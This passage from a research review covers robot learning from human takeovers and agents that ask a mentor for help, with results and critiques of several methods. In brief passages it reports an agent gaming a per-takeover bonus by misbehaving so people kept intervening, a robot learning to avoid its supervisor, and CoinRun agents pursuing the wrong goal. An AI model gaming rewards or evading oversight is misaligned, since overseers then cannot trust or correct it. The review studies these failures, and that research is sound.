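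The intervention rate, averaged over 20 episodes, fell during HIL-SERL's training and eventually reached 0%. The takeovers also became shorter. With HG-DAgger, the rate didn't fall consistently.

A falling takeover rate can mean that the policy is improving, but it can also mean that the operator has become more patient or less attentive. The trials without takeovers are needed to check which is happening. The rate also applies only to the training conditions. An operator who no longer needs to intervene may have to resume takeovers if the factory switches to a memory module with a different shape.

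### Moving the object and forcing the gripper open

Luo and colleagues also disturbed the trained robots during their tasks. They moved the motherboard while an arm was inserting a memory module, and the arm followed the board and finished. They forced the grippers open while two arms were passing an object or fitting the dashboard part, and the arms picked the item up again. They bent and moved the timing belt during assembly, and the arms adjusted. When they knocked a USB connector out of the gripper or left it badly positioned, the robot let go and took a better grip.

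Nobody corrected the robots during these tests, so the recoveries came from the policies themselves. But Luo and colleagues present the tests as examples, without success rates, and they didn't apply the same disturbances to robots trained by imitation or without takeovers. The tests show that the policies can recover, but not how often they do or whether the human takeovers during training made them better at it.

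The researchers give the takeovers little direct credit. They attribute the recoveries to what the robots learned by exploring on their own. For the moving motherboard, they credit how the system represents position. The policy receives the gripper's position relative to its starting point, which varies between attempts. Varying the starting point has the same effect for the policy as moving the socket.

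The positions the arm visited while learning to insert memory modules fit this account. As training went on, they formed a funnel, wide at the start and narrow near the slot. Inside the funnel, the critic learned to distinguish sharply between good actions and slightly different ones. With HG-DAgger the funnel was less distinct. An arm trained throughout such a funnel can probably return to its path after a small push, but a larger push may move it somewhere it never visited in training. The starting position in this task varied by only 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and Luo and colleagues did not test their robots in unstructured environments.

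### π∗0.6: corrections in a larger system

HIL-SERL trains a small policy for each task, while π∗0.6 starts from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Physical Intelligence, the company that built π∗0.6, describes three training steps: demonstrations, coaching through corrections, and practice without help. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used this method to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso.

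The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of a specific task. Next, robots attempt the task, and an expert monitors some of the attempts and can take over. People label every attempt as a success or a failure, and a critic learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success.

The critic's predictions show which actions helped. Suppose it predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 130. The robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is 170 instead, the robot is 20 steps behind. Actions that put the robot far enough ahead are labeled "positive", and the others "negative". The policy trains on both kinds of action with their labels. In use, it receives the label "positive" so that it produces the better kind.

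Expert corrections are exempt from this assessment and always receive the label "positive", which is reasonable only if the corrections are good. HIL-SERL depends less on this assumption, because its critic can give a human's action a low value.

The final model completed more than twice as many espressos and mixed laundry items per hour as the same model trained on demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. Some experiments used no corrections, which helps separate the effect of corrections from the effect of practice. Each of those in the table had two rounds of data collection.

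| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |
| Assemble boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with them | Twice as many successes per hour |

Autonomous practice accounts for all the improvement in the two T-shirt experiments. For boxes, 37.5% of the attempts included corrections, but Amin and colleagues did not train a version without them, so no one can tell how much the corrections contributed to the improvement. The same is true for espresso and mixed laundry.

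Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find by itself. They don't expect operators to improve subtler qualities such as speed. Since successes per hour depend heavily on speed, practice probably produced much of the gain on the other tasks too.

### Handing the takeovers to a model

An operator who has to watch and correct a robot for hours can't do much else. UniIntervene (June 2026), a system by Deng, Gao and colleagues, learns to make most of the takeovers itself. It checks for attempts that have stopped making progress, which they think take more of an operator's effort than dangerous ones.

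The system needs a measure of progress, V. A model learns this from recorded attempts, in which V rises evenly from 0 to 1 if the attempt succeeded and stays at 0 if it failed. A low value isn't enough reason to intervene, because an arm often makes little progress while it is aligning a part or adjusting its grip. UniIntervene therefore considers the trend over the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ), summed over i = 0 to 7

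Here ΔVᵢ is the change in progress i steps ago, and 0.005 is the progress expected at each step. Suppose a memory module is caught on the edge of its slot and V is 0.4. R is about 0.017 if V hasn't changed for eight steps, and about −0.017 if V has been rising by 0.01 per step. A neural network predicts R, and the system intervenes when the prediction reaches 0.

UniIntervene gets the robot moving again by searching a memory of 120 to 240 earlier situations per task for the one most like the present. Each stored situation is paired with a better state that the robot reached later in the same attempt. A recovery policy then steers the arm towards the better state paired with the closest match, and the RL buffer stores the steps as training data. The operator can still take over if this fails.

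Deng and colleagues compared UniIntervene with HIL-SERL on five tasks, including inserting a flexible tube and folding a towel. Operators controlled 34.3% of training steps with HIL-SERL and 14.6% with UniIntervene, a 57% reduction. Success rose from 81% to 88%; the reported 8.6% improvement is relative. Each method had 100 test trials, so the difference in success could easily be due to chance.

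The 57% counts only steps in the new training runs, so it also leaves out the human interventions in the earlier attempts that UniIntervene learned from. Deng and colleagues do not say whether the recovery policy stayed active in the final trials, so the 88% may measure the trained policy with the recovery policy's help.

UniIntervene stays fixed while the robot's policy improves, so it may keep helping in situations that the policy has learned to handle. UniIntervene++ (Lin and colleagues, October 2026) instead learns during training what should control the arm. It can leave the policy in charge, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a short program that moves the arm and grips objects based on their estimated positions. The system receives a small penalty each time it uses one of the last two options, which encourages it to leave the policy in control when it can.

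The length of the periodic tests without helpers also depends on how well the policy performs. The policy passes a test if it makes enough progress compared with a demonstration and stays close enough to the demonstrated path. Tests get longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the arm strays too far or needs a safety intervention. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate when working alone rose from 0% to 88%.

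Across five tasks, UniIntervene++ succeeded in 269 of 300 trials, compared with 251 for HIL-SERL. Its human intervention rate was very low because automatic helpers replaced human help. The robots still needed about as much help overall, with people or automatic helpers controlling 56% of the training steps, compared with the 54% that people controlled in HIL-SERL.

Intervention rates are also hard to compare between studies. While HIL-SERL trained robots to wipe a whiteboard, operators controlled 30.5% of the steps in the experiments by Deng and colleagues and 63.1% in those by Lin and colleagues, yet the trained robots succeeded 85% of the time in both. The operators' habits or details of the set-up may affect the intervention rate as much as the method does.

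People still have to provide demonstrations and be ready to intervene when the robot does something dangerous. With UniIntervene++, most human takeovers happened early in training, when the policy was exploring and could reach unsafe states. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a human controlled the robot for 0.3% of that time, or about 24 seconds. If an operator has to stay beside the robot throughout, however, their working time falls much less than the time they spend steering.

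The automatic helpers also depend on human preparation. One needs a successful demonstration to follow, and the other needs a plan for the task. When Lin and colleagues tested two tasks without the program that carries out this plan, robots failed every trial. UniIntervene also recovers less reliably from failures that its memory doesn't cover. Both systems therefore leave unfamiliar problems to the human, and a change in the environment is likely to produce more of these problems.

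### From faster training to coping with change

There are good reasons to think takeovers could make a policy more robust. They begin in states the policy reached by itself, so the data, as in DAgger, includes examples of how to recover from bad states. A robot may also be unable to learn the task without them. The robot that trained on the dashboard task without takeovers never succeeded, so it had no skill that could still work after a disturbance.

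Learning from its own mistakes can also help a robot handle disturbances that resemble them. When a person forces a gripper open, the result looks much like a failed grasp, which probably happened many times in training. This could explain why HIL-SERL's robots recovered so well.

New lighting poses a different problem, because it can change every image the policy receives without resembling any earlier mistake. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, points out that HIL-SERL and similar systems do not explicitly address robustness to visual changes. Takeovers can also reduce useful practice. If an operator always steps in just before the robot drops something, the robot gets little experience of picking up dropped objects.

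In a more demanding change of setting, a robot running π∗0.6 folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Another made espresso for 13 hours. These are encouraging signs that the policies can work outside their training conditions. But Amin and colleagues did not report how an earlier version of the model performed in the same home, so the demonstration doesn't show whether practice or corrections made the model more robust.

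Deng and colleagues varied the positions of objects at the start of each UniIntervene trial, but they did not report tests in which someone disturbed the robot. Other researchers moved objects while robots were working and found that a high success rate in the original setting did not necessarily indicate strong robustness (*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025)), so high success in normal conditions can't substitute for tests with disturbances.

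Comparing policies trained with and without interventions is most informative if both succeed equally often before conditions change. In HIL-SERL, robots inserting memory modules succeeded in 100% of trials after training with takeovers and 48% after training without them. If a disturbance cut both success rates by a quarter, they would fall to 75% and 36%. The robots trained with takeovers would still succeed more often, even though both groups had lost the same proportion of their successes.

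## When the supervisor is late, inconsistent or wrong

Robot arms that learn from takeovers depend on the operator's timing and skill. π∗0.6 relies on both heavily because it labels every expert correction as good. But operators react late, judge the same situation inconsistently, and make mistakes at the controls. Several research groups have measured these faults and designed learning rules that tolerate them.

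### When people step in

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people time their interventions. They collected 100 videos in which π0, a predecessor of π∗0.6, failed at one of 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of each operator's interventions varied by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. One operator was much less consistent, with 39% of their interventions varying by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

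Someone supervising a live robot may be even less consistent than the operators, who after the first viewing knew how each attempt would fail.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied what prompts people to step in. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while HIL-SERL trained it. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled about 40,000 of them. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its critic to estimate how promising each state was (V*).

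Many earlier models of human supervisors assumed that people respond to a single bad action. But the robot's actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. The difference lay in the robot's recent progress. People tended to step in after V* had levelled off or fallen for a while, so Teegavarapu and colleagues proposed a simple model:

chance of intervention = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

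Here k is the number of steps over which the person judges progress, and δ is the threshold below which progress counts as stalled. The best fit was k = 9, close to the eight-step window that UniIntervene uses to detect a stalled attempt. On held-out data, the model predicted 61% of the interventions, versus 45% for a model based on bad actions. However, only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened, so it is still hard to predict when people will intervene.

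A supervisor who waits for progress to stall before intervening will be too late to prevent failures that happen without a stall. For example, a robot walking briskly towards a glass staircase appears to be doing well until it falls.

Even roughly timed interventions can be informative. Kelly and colleagues used the times when a driver took over to set a threshold for their policy's uncertainty. In simulation, the policy crashed 12 times as often per metre when it started in states above the threshold as in similar states below it.

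### What people do once they have control

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored corrections by estimating how many steps the robot would need to reach its goal after the person's action, then dividing this by the number it would need after the best action. A score of 1 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. Corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than when they began. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. These scores depend on the reference critic, which is itself an estimate.

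A good correction can also conflict with what the policy is learning. Suppose a robot is learning to grasp a can from the left, and the operator always steers it to the right. Either grasp works, but a policy that averages the two may drive the gripper into the can. In the experiments, the trained policies often preferred different actions from those people had shown them in the same states, although people and policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time.

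During training, human errors directly affect the performance of the pair. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, proved a limit on how often the pair does something the supervisor would not want:

share of unwanted actions ≤ κ + ε·ψ

Here κ is the share of steps at which the agent does something unwanted and the supervisor fails to intervene, ε is the chance that the supervisor's own action is unwanted, and ψ is the intervention rate. If a supervisor misses unwanted actions at 1% of steps, errs in 5% of their own actions and intervenes at 20% of steps, the limit is 2%. If the environment changes and these figures rise to 4%, 15% and 50%, the limit rises to 11.5%.

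### Copying the supervisor

What the policy learns from these interventions depends on the learning rule. HG-DAgger imitates them. In round i, it collects this data:

D_i = {(o_t, π_H(x_t)) for every step t with g(x_t) = 1}

Each entry pairs what the policy could observe, o_t, with what the human did while in control (g = 1).

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained with HG-DAgger neither crashed nor left the road. A policy trained with the original DAgger crashed once and left the road once, and one trained on demonstrations alone crashed once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that this test was too small for firm conclusions.

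Imitation learning gives a robot no way to recognise a bad correction. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, robots learned to hang a decorative knot on a hook, which takes operators a long time because the knot is soft and the hook is small. The success rate of HG-DAgger, an imitation method, dropped to 40% as more poor corrections entered its training data.

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the method of Peng and colleagues, also learns from the action that the supervisor rejected. At every step of a takeover, it records the human's action a_h and the action a_n that the agent would have taken. It then trains the critic to reduce

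(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

This pushes the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the agent's action towards −1. The task itself gives no reward. For all recorded steps, including those without intervention, a standard critic update moves Q(s, a) towards γ·max Q(s′, a′), which spreads the values to other states.

Peng and colleagues trained PVP on 50 scenes in a driving simulator and tested it, without human help, on 50 others with different roads. The policy reached its destination in 85.7% of the tests. HG-DAgger succeeded in only 4.5%, although people had controlled 76% of its training steps, compared with 37% of PVP's. Without the spreading of values, PVP's success rate was 22%.

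Learning from the rejected actions and the agent's own driving seems to help a policy cope with unfamiliar roads. But a reinforcement learning algorithm with no human help reached 82%. It needed a million steps and a hand-written reward, while PVP needed 40,000 steps. Human help made learning about 25 times faster, but it is less clear that it made the policy more robust. Peng and colleagues also reported results from the best version saved during each training run, and they repeated the human experiments only a few times.

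An agent can also make the supervisor's job harder. In another simulator, adding randomness to the PVP agent's actions cut its success rate from 73% to 20%. The participants said the car swerved back and forth, which made it hard to react when it suddenly headed for the side of the road.

PVP assumes that people always demonstrate the right action. If a change in the environment misleads the supervisor, the method may give the wrong action a value of +1 and the right one −1.

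### Penalising the step before a takeover

Supervisors can often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. Their method, RLIF, therefore gives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The critic passes this penalty back to earlier steps, so the policy learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers.

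The Sarsa robot described earlier also learned to avoid its supervisor. That was a flaw because being stopped at the doorway didn't mean the robot had done anything wrong. RLIF makes avoiding the supervisor the goal, so it depends on takeovers being a sign of bad behaviour.

Luo and colleagues proved limits on how far the trained policies can fall short of the best possible one:

RLIF: min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

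DAgger: V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ)

Here V* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the supervisor's own control, and V_ref is the value of the policy the supervisor has in mind when judging the robot. The last term depends on how bad an action must be before the supervisor objects (δ) and how often the learner departs from the supervisor's choices (ε). Suppose the best driving policy scores 100, the supervisor's own driving scores 40, and the policy the supervisor has in mind when judging scores 95. The first term is then 5 for RLIF and 60 for DAgger.

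In experiments with RLIF and HG-DAgger, a program supervised a simulated walking robot, using corrections from a policy that scored only about 20 on a scale where 100 is a strong expert. When the program timed its interventions well, RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger 12. As the program judged the robot less accurately, RLIF's score fell to 67 and then 34, and with random timing it was 19. RLIF can thus work with poor corrections, but it needs a supervisor who judges well when to intervene.

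RLIF also worked when a real person supervised a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials, and in another task it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

Inconsistent timing weakens RLIF's signal. If an operator's timing varies by 3.3 seconds, the penalties for the same failure can be 33 steps apart on a robot that acts ten times a second. Zhang and colleagues suspect that late or inaccurate interventions explain why RLIF did poorly at plugging in a USB connector, where the operator's view was partly blocked.

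RLIF's reward also doesn't depend on whether the robot finishes the task. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a robot trained on this reward alone did well for the first 3,000 steps and then got worse quickly. It had learned to avoid interventions, but nothing guided it towards finishing the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a reward for success when they compared RLIF with their own method.

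Another reason for caution about RLIF's simulated results is that the simulated supervisor reacted to single bad actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the choice of simulated supervisor can change which learning method looks best. They ranked six methods by their success with four real people. A simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress reproduced this ranking exactly, while one that reacted to bad actions made HG-DAgger look too good.

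### Estimating the whole spread of outcomes

GAINS keeps RLIF's penalty of −1 and adds a reward of 10 for success. Because people vary in when they intervene, the same action in the same state may bring a penalty one time and not another. An ordinary critic learns only the average return. If one way of pushing a box returns 8 half the time and −2 the other half, and another way always returns 3, the critic rates them equally because both average 3.

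The critic in GAINS estimates the whole distribution of returns. It consists of two networks, each with 25 values that divide the range of possible returns, from bad outcomes to good ones. Training moves these values towards targets of the form

y = r + γ·z′

where z′ is one of the estimated values for the next step. GAINS discards the highest of these targets to counter over-optimism.

During training, GAINS draws several candidate actions from the policy, averages the lower part of each one's estimated returns, and picks the action with the highest average. In the box example, the lower half of the outcomes averages −2 for the risky push and 3 for the steady one, so GAINS chooses the steady push.

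Zhang and colleagues removed parts of GAINS and tested it on a robot that had to arrange boxes. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and there were 28 more safety violations on average. Success fell more, by 30.7%, without the setting that stops the critic from treating the large success reward as an outlier. Part of GAINS's advantage may therefore have little to do with inconsistent people. The researchers did not test this directly by comparing training under consistent and inconsistent timing.

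### Rewarding the correction but not the trouble before it

Q-OIL uses a correction as a hint about where to explore. It gives the policy a bonus for actions like the human's and weakly encourages imitation, but the policy can still learn different actions if they work better.

Peng and colleagues tried a simple bonus, a reward of 1 for every step under human control, and their agent learned nothing useful. It could earn the most by constantly misbehaving so that the person kept taking over.

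Q-OIL avoids this with two critics, which learn towards different targets:

Task critic: r + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, and b is the bonus, which applies only while the human has control. The policy follows the optimistic critic. But both critics use the task critic to estimate future returns, so neither passes the bonus back to earlier steps.

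Suppose a robot can approach a slot carefully or jam a memory module against the slot's edge. When it jams the module, a person takes over for one step. The bonus is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. The robot has not yet succeeded at the task, so all task rewards so far are 0. The policy has learned to repeat the person's action when the module is jammed.

With a single critic, the person's action is worth 0.5. The critic passes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 back to the action that jammed the module, while the careful approach is worth 0, so the robot learns to jam the module. If the takeover lasted ten steps, each with a bonus, the critic would pass back about 2.9, which is more than the reward of 1 for completing the task.

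With separate critics, the optimistic critic still gives the person's action a value of 0.5, so the robot learns how to free a jammed module. But the value it passes back to the jam comes from the task critic, which has never received a bonus. That value is 0, so jamming the module looks no better than a careful approach.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. Success was stable across this range with separate critics but collapsed at high bonuses with a single critic. The effect of the bonus fades during training because takeovers become rarer and make up a smaller share of the data.

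PVP's critic appears to have a similar leak, since it passes the +1 for a human action back to the step before the takeover. This may matter less in PVP because good driving also leads to states with values close to 1.

When real people supervised the training, Q-OIL did better than the methods it was compared with. Four participants each trained a simulated arm with six methods on two tasks, 48 runs in total. Q-OIL had the highest success rates, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On a real arm, one supervisor trained policies to put a pen in a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

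The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model that controlled two arms. They compared it with a version that had no bonus.

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human share of steps without bonus | Human share of steps with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans into a beaker | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

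The bottle task had 30 trials per method, enough to rule out luck in the trials themselves. The coffee task had only ten per method, so the difference between three successes and seven could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons also seem to rest on one training run per method, and another run might have given different results.

Q-OIL's advantage over HG-DAgger and other imitation methods was largest with the weakest supervisors. In simulation, when a perfect policy supplied the corrections, those methods did about as well as Q-OIL. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the starting positions in many of their tests but did not disturb the robots during an attempt, so their results measure skill and learning speed rather than robustness.

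### Trusting the supervisor where they are consistent

A person may be reliable in one part of a task and not in another. When operators trained a robot to hang the decorative knot, they all picked it up in much the same way, but their movements varied near the hook. SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, imitates people closely where they are consistent and relies more on its critic where they aren't. It trains the policy to reduce

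[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)·‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

Here β(s) is the average action that people take in state s, according to a model trained on their interventions. The weight λ(s) rises when the policy's action differs from β(s) by more than the variation in human actions allows, and falls when the difference is back within that range. If λ is 3, imitation has three quarters of the total weight. On one task, λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled at about 0.3, which gives imitation just under a quarter of the weight.

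This made training less sensitive to the operator's skill. Two operators each trained policies with SiLRI and HG-DAgger. The skilled operator needed 99 steps to push a T-shaped block into place, and the unskilled one needed 125. Towards the end of an hour's training, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time on average and was fairly stable. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, but the lower end of its confidence range dropped to 40%. These ranges are rough because each method had only two training runs.

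The researchers also gave operators rules about when to step in. The operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, the operator lets it carry on until time runs out, and steps in early only if it has made the same error in the same place twice. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The researchers had found that correcting every small mistake made policies too reliant on help. These rules suit a robot pushing a block, but not one near a staircase, where a failure can do damage.

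### Disturbing the trained robots

Zhang and colleagues tested whether policies trained with different learning rules could recover from brief disturbances. They used four simulated tasks and 100 trials for each method, and nobody intervened during the trials.

| Task | Disturbance |
|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | Random errors in the robot's movements for 5 steps |
| Arrange boxes | Random errors in the robot's movements for 10 steps |
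| Open a cabinet | After contact, random errors or a forced move away from the handle, for 5 steps |
| Straighten a rope | After contact, movements twice as large as intended for 2 steps, with up and down swapped in half of the trials |

Policies trained with GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average. The paper reports this as 43% higher than HIL-SERL, probably meaning 43 percentage points, which would put HIL-SERL at about 37%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

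But part of the gap may reflect a difference in skill at the tasks, since GAINS arranged the boxes in 94% of undisturbed trials and HIL-SERL did so far less often.

The corrections in these simulations were also better than real ones. People decided when to intervene, but trained policies then made the corrections. These policies had practised with random errors in their own movements, so they could show the learners how to recover from disturbances much like those in the test. For the boxes and the rope, the researchers had trained the correcting policies with GAINS, which might favour a learner that uses the same method. Zhang and colleagues also trained real robots with human corrections, but they did not report testing those robots with disturbances.

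*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* used real corrections and real robots. After training, the researchers moved the objects during each attempt, for example by shifting a bin just as the gripper approached its lid. The table gives success rates without and with such disturbances, with 15 disturbed trials for each method and task. ConRFT combines reinforcement learning with a fixed amount of imitation.

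| Method | Close bin | Pick up spoon | Push T-shaped block | Hang knot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93% → 7% | 87% → 27% | 53% → 27% | 53% → 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% → 33% | 47% → 27% | 27% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| ConRFT | 100% → 47% | 87% → 60% | 47% → 27% | 0% → 0% |
| SiLRI | 100% → 93% | 87% → 80% | 67% → 47% | 100% → 53% |

HIL-SERL did worse here than in its original experiments, probably because the tasks required more exploration. Objects could move by up to 30 centimetres, compared with less than 10 in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely.

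The bin and spoon tasks allow the fairest comparison, because several methods did equally well on them before the disturbances. All four methods closed the bin in at least 93% of undisturbed trials, but with disturbances their success rates ranged from 7% to 93%. On the spoon task, HG-DAgger, ConRFT and SiLRI each succeeded in 87% of undisturbed trials, but in only 27%, 60% and 80% of disturbed ones, respectively. The same operator supervised every method on a given task, so differences between people can't explain these gaps. With similar human help, the differences in how often the policies recovered came from the learning rule.

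SiLRI's failures with the knot suggest the same thing. After somebody moved the knot, the arm usually reached it but then failed to close the gripper, the only part of the robot that SiLRI trained by simple imitation.

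## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

If an agent asks for help when it needs it, its supervisor doesn't have to watch it constantly, as supervisors of the robot arms did. But the agent then has to detect when its decisions are unreliable, often in situations it has never encountered. Researchers have studied this problem closely in a simple video game, where after a small change the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong purpose.

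### The moved coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin is moved, agents trained on the standard game still dodge the enemies and obstacles but run past the coin to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and reaching the right end always went together, so the rewards did not favour one goal over the other. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but no longer does.

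A success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way still got the moved coin in 59% of levels, presumably by running into it on the way, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. Only the trained agent's behaviour showed that it wasn't looking for the coin.

More varied training can prevent the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. But to vary the training this way, a designer has to know in advance that the coin might move. Asking for help could also work for changes nobody foresaw.

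### When the CoinRun agent asks

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this with two agents in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. The first had trained with the coin at the far right, and the second, which stood in for a human expert, had trained with moved coins. The first agent played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The agent scored 10 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise.

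They compared eight rules for deciding when to ask.

| What the rule uses | The agent asks when |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | Its most likely action has a low probability |
| Highest logit | The raw score behind that probability is low |
| Probability of the chosen action | The action it has drawn has a low probability |
| Logit of the chosen action | The raw score of that action is low |
| Entropy | Its probabilities are spread over many actions |
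| Game image | The image looks unlike those from training |
| Internal features | The policy network's compressed version of the image looks unlike those from training |
| Chance | A random draw picks the step |

The two image rules use Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map training examples close to a single point. The further a new example lands from that point, the more unusual it is.

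Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from training data. For example, the agent might ask for help when its highest probability was lower than in 80% of training steps.

With this threshold, the agent asked for help in about 20% of test steps, as it had in training. The two rates also matched at other thresholds, so by these measures the agent was hardly more uncertain in the test than in training, even though the coin had moved.

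All five rules based on action probabilities did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The rule based on the game image did barely better than these five, and the rule based on internal features did clearly better. But asking at random beat all five probability rules and roughly matched the other two.

The timing of the requests explains much of this. With the probability rules, the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin. It asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had not ended. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough to help. If an agent asks at random in 10% of steps and spends ten steps near the coin, the chance that it asks at least once there is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

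To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules directly on levels with moved coins, which would be impossible for an unforeseen change. Both did far better than the other rules, and better than the expert playing alone. With the rule that received the game image, the agent asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that received only the agent's internal features, the agent asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

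The agent's internal features therefore seem to contain no information about the coin. The agent could earn every reward in training without this information, so training did not push its network to represent the coin. A rule that relies on these features can't react to the coin's new position, whatever its threshold.

The agent also learned nothing from the expert's actions in these tests. The expert's help made the two together more robust, but the agent alone would still run past the coin.

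### Nineteen environments and no winner

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) generalized this into a problem they call learning to yield and request control. At every step, a rule decides whether a novice or an expert controls the novice's body, including when the novice takes control back. The novice has mastered its training tasks but has never worked with the expert, and the rule must be chosen without using the expert or the new environment.

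Each step under the expert's control has a price:

r = R(s, a) − α·R̄

Here R(s, a) is the task reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the size of the penalty for help. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2, and with α = 0.5, 20 steps of help reduce the agent's reward by 2 points. The final score combines results for several values of α.

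The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid puzzles, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. The test versions have larger grids, harder levels, or objects with new shapes and colours. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 rules, including most of those from the CoinRun study.

The researchers chose thresholds with a rehearsal in the training environment. A deliberately undertrained agent played the novice, and the real novice played the expert. Methods that used this rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the researchers left out environments where they couldn't make the rehearsal similar enough to the test, so the rehearsal may work less well elsewhere.

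No method was best overall. The most successful ones came first in only three environments, and asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the novice's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments.

Danesh and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training rules directly in the test environments with the expert available. Ordinary rules did nearly as well in three environments. On a box-packing task, the best ordinary rule scored 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the weakest rule trained in the test environment. On the other four robot-arm tasks, the rules trained in the test environments were ahead by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

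Better thresholds would not close most of this gap. Choosing among the same candidate rules using the real test conditions raised scores little in most environments, while replacing the candidates with the specially trained neural networks raised them substantially in ten. A single threshold seems too simple for many of these tasks. As in CoinRun, rules that received the raw observations usually did better than those that received only the novice's internal features, here in 15 of 19 environments.

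The experts in the benchmark were all programs, and the penalty for using their help was the same at every step. A human supervisor may be slow or inconsistent, and their time may be more valuable at some moments than at others.

### What a mentor can guarantee

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether an agent can learn safely when a single mistake may be irreparable. At each step t, the agent receives an input x_t and either picks an action y_t or asks a mentor, who reveals the action π_m(x_t) they would take. The agent never finds out how risky an action was and learns only from the mentor's answers.

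Let μ_t(x, y) be the chance that action y avoids catastrophe at step t. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these chances, and the agent's shortfall, or regret, is

R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π_m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the agent's regret is 0.63. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

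The mentor must follow a fixed policy, but that policy need not be the best one. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it ensures safety only to the extent that the mentor is safe.

The other main assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

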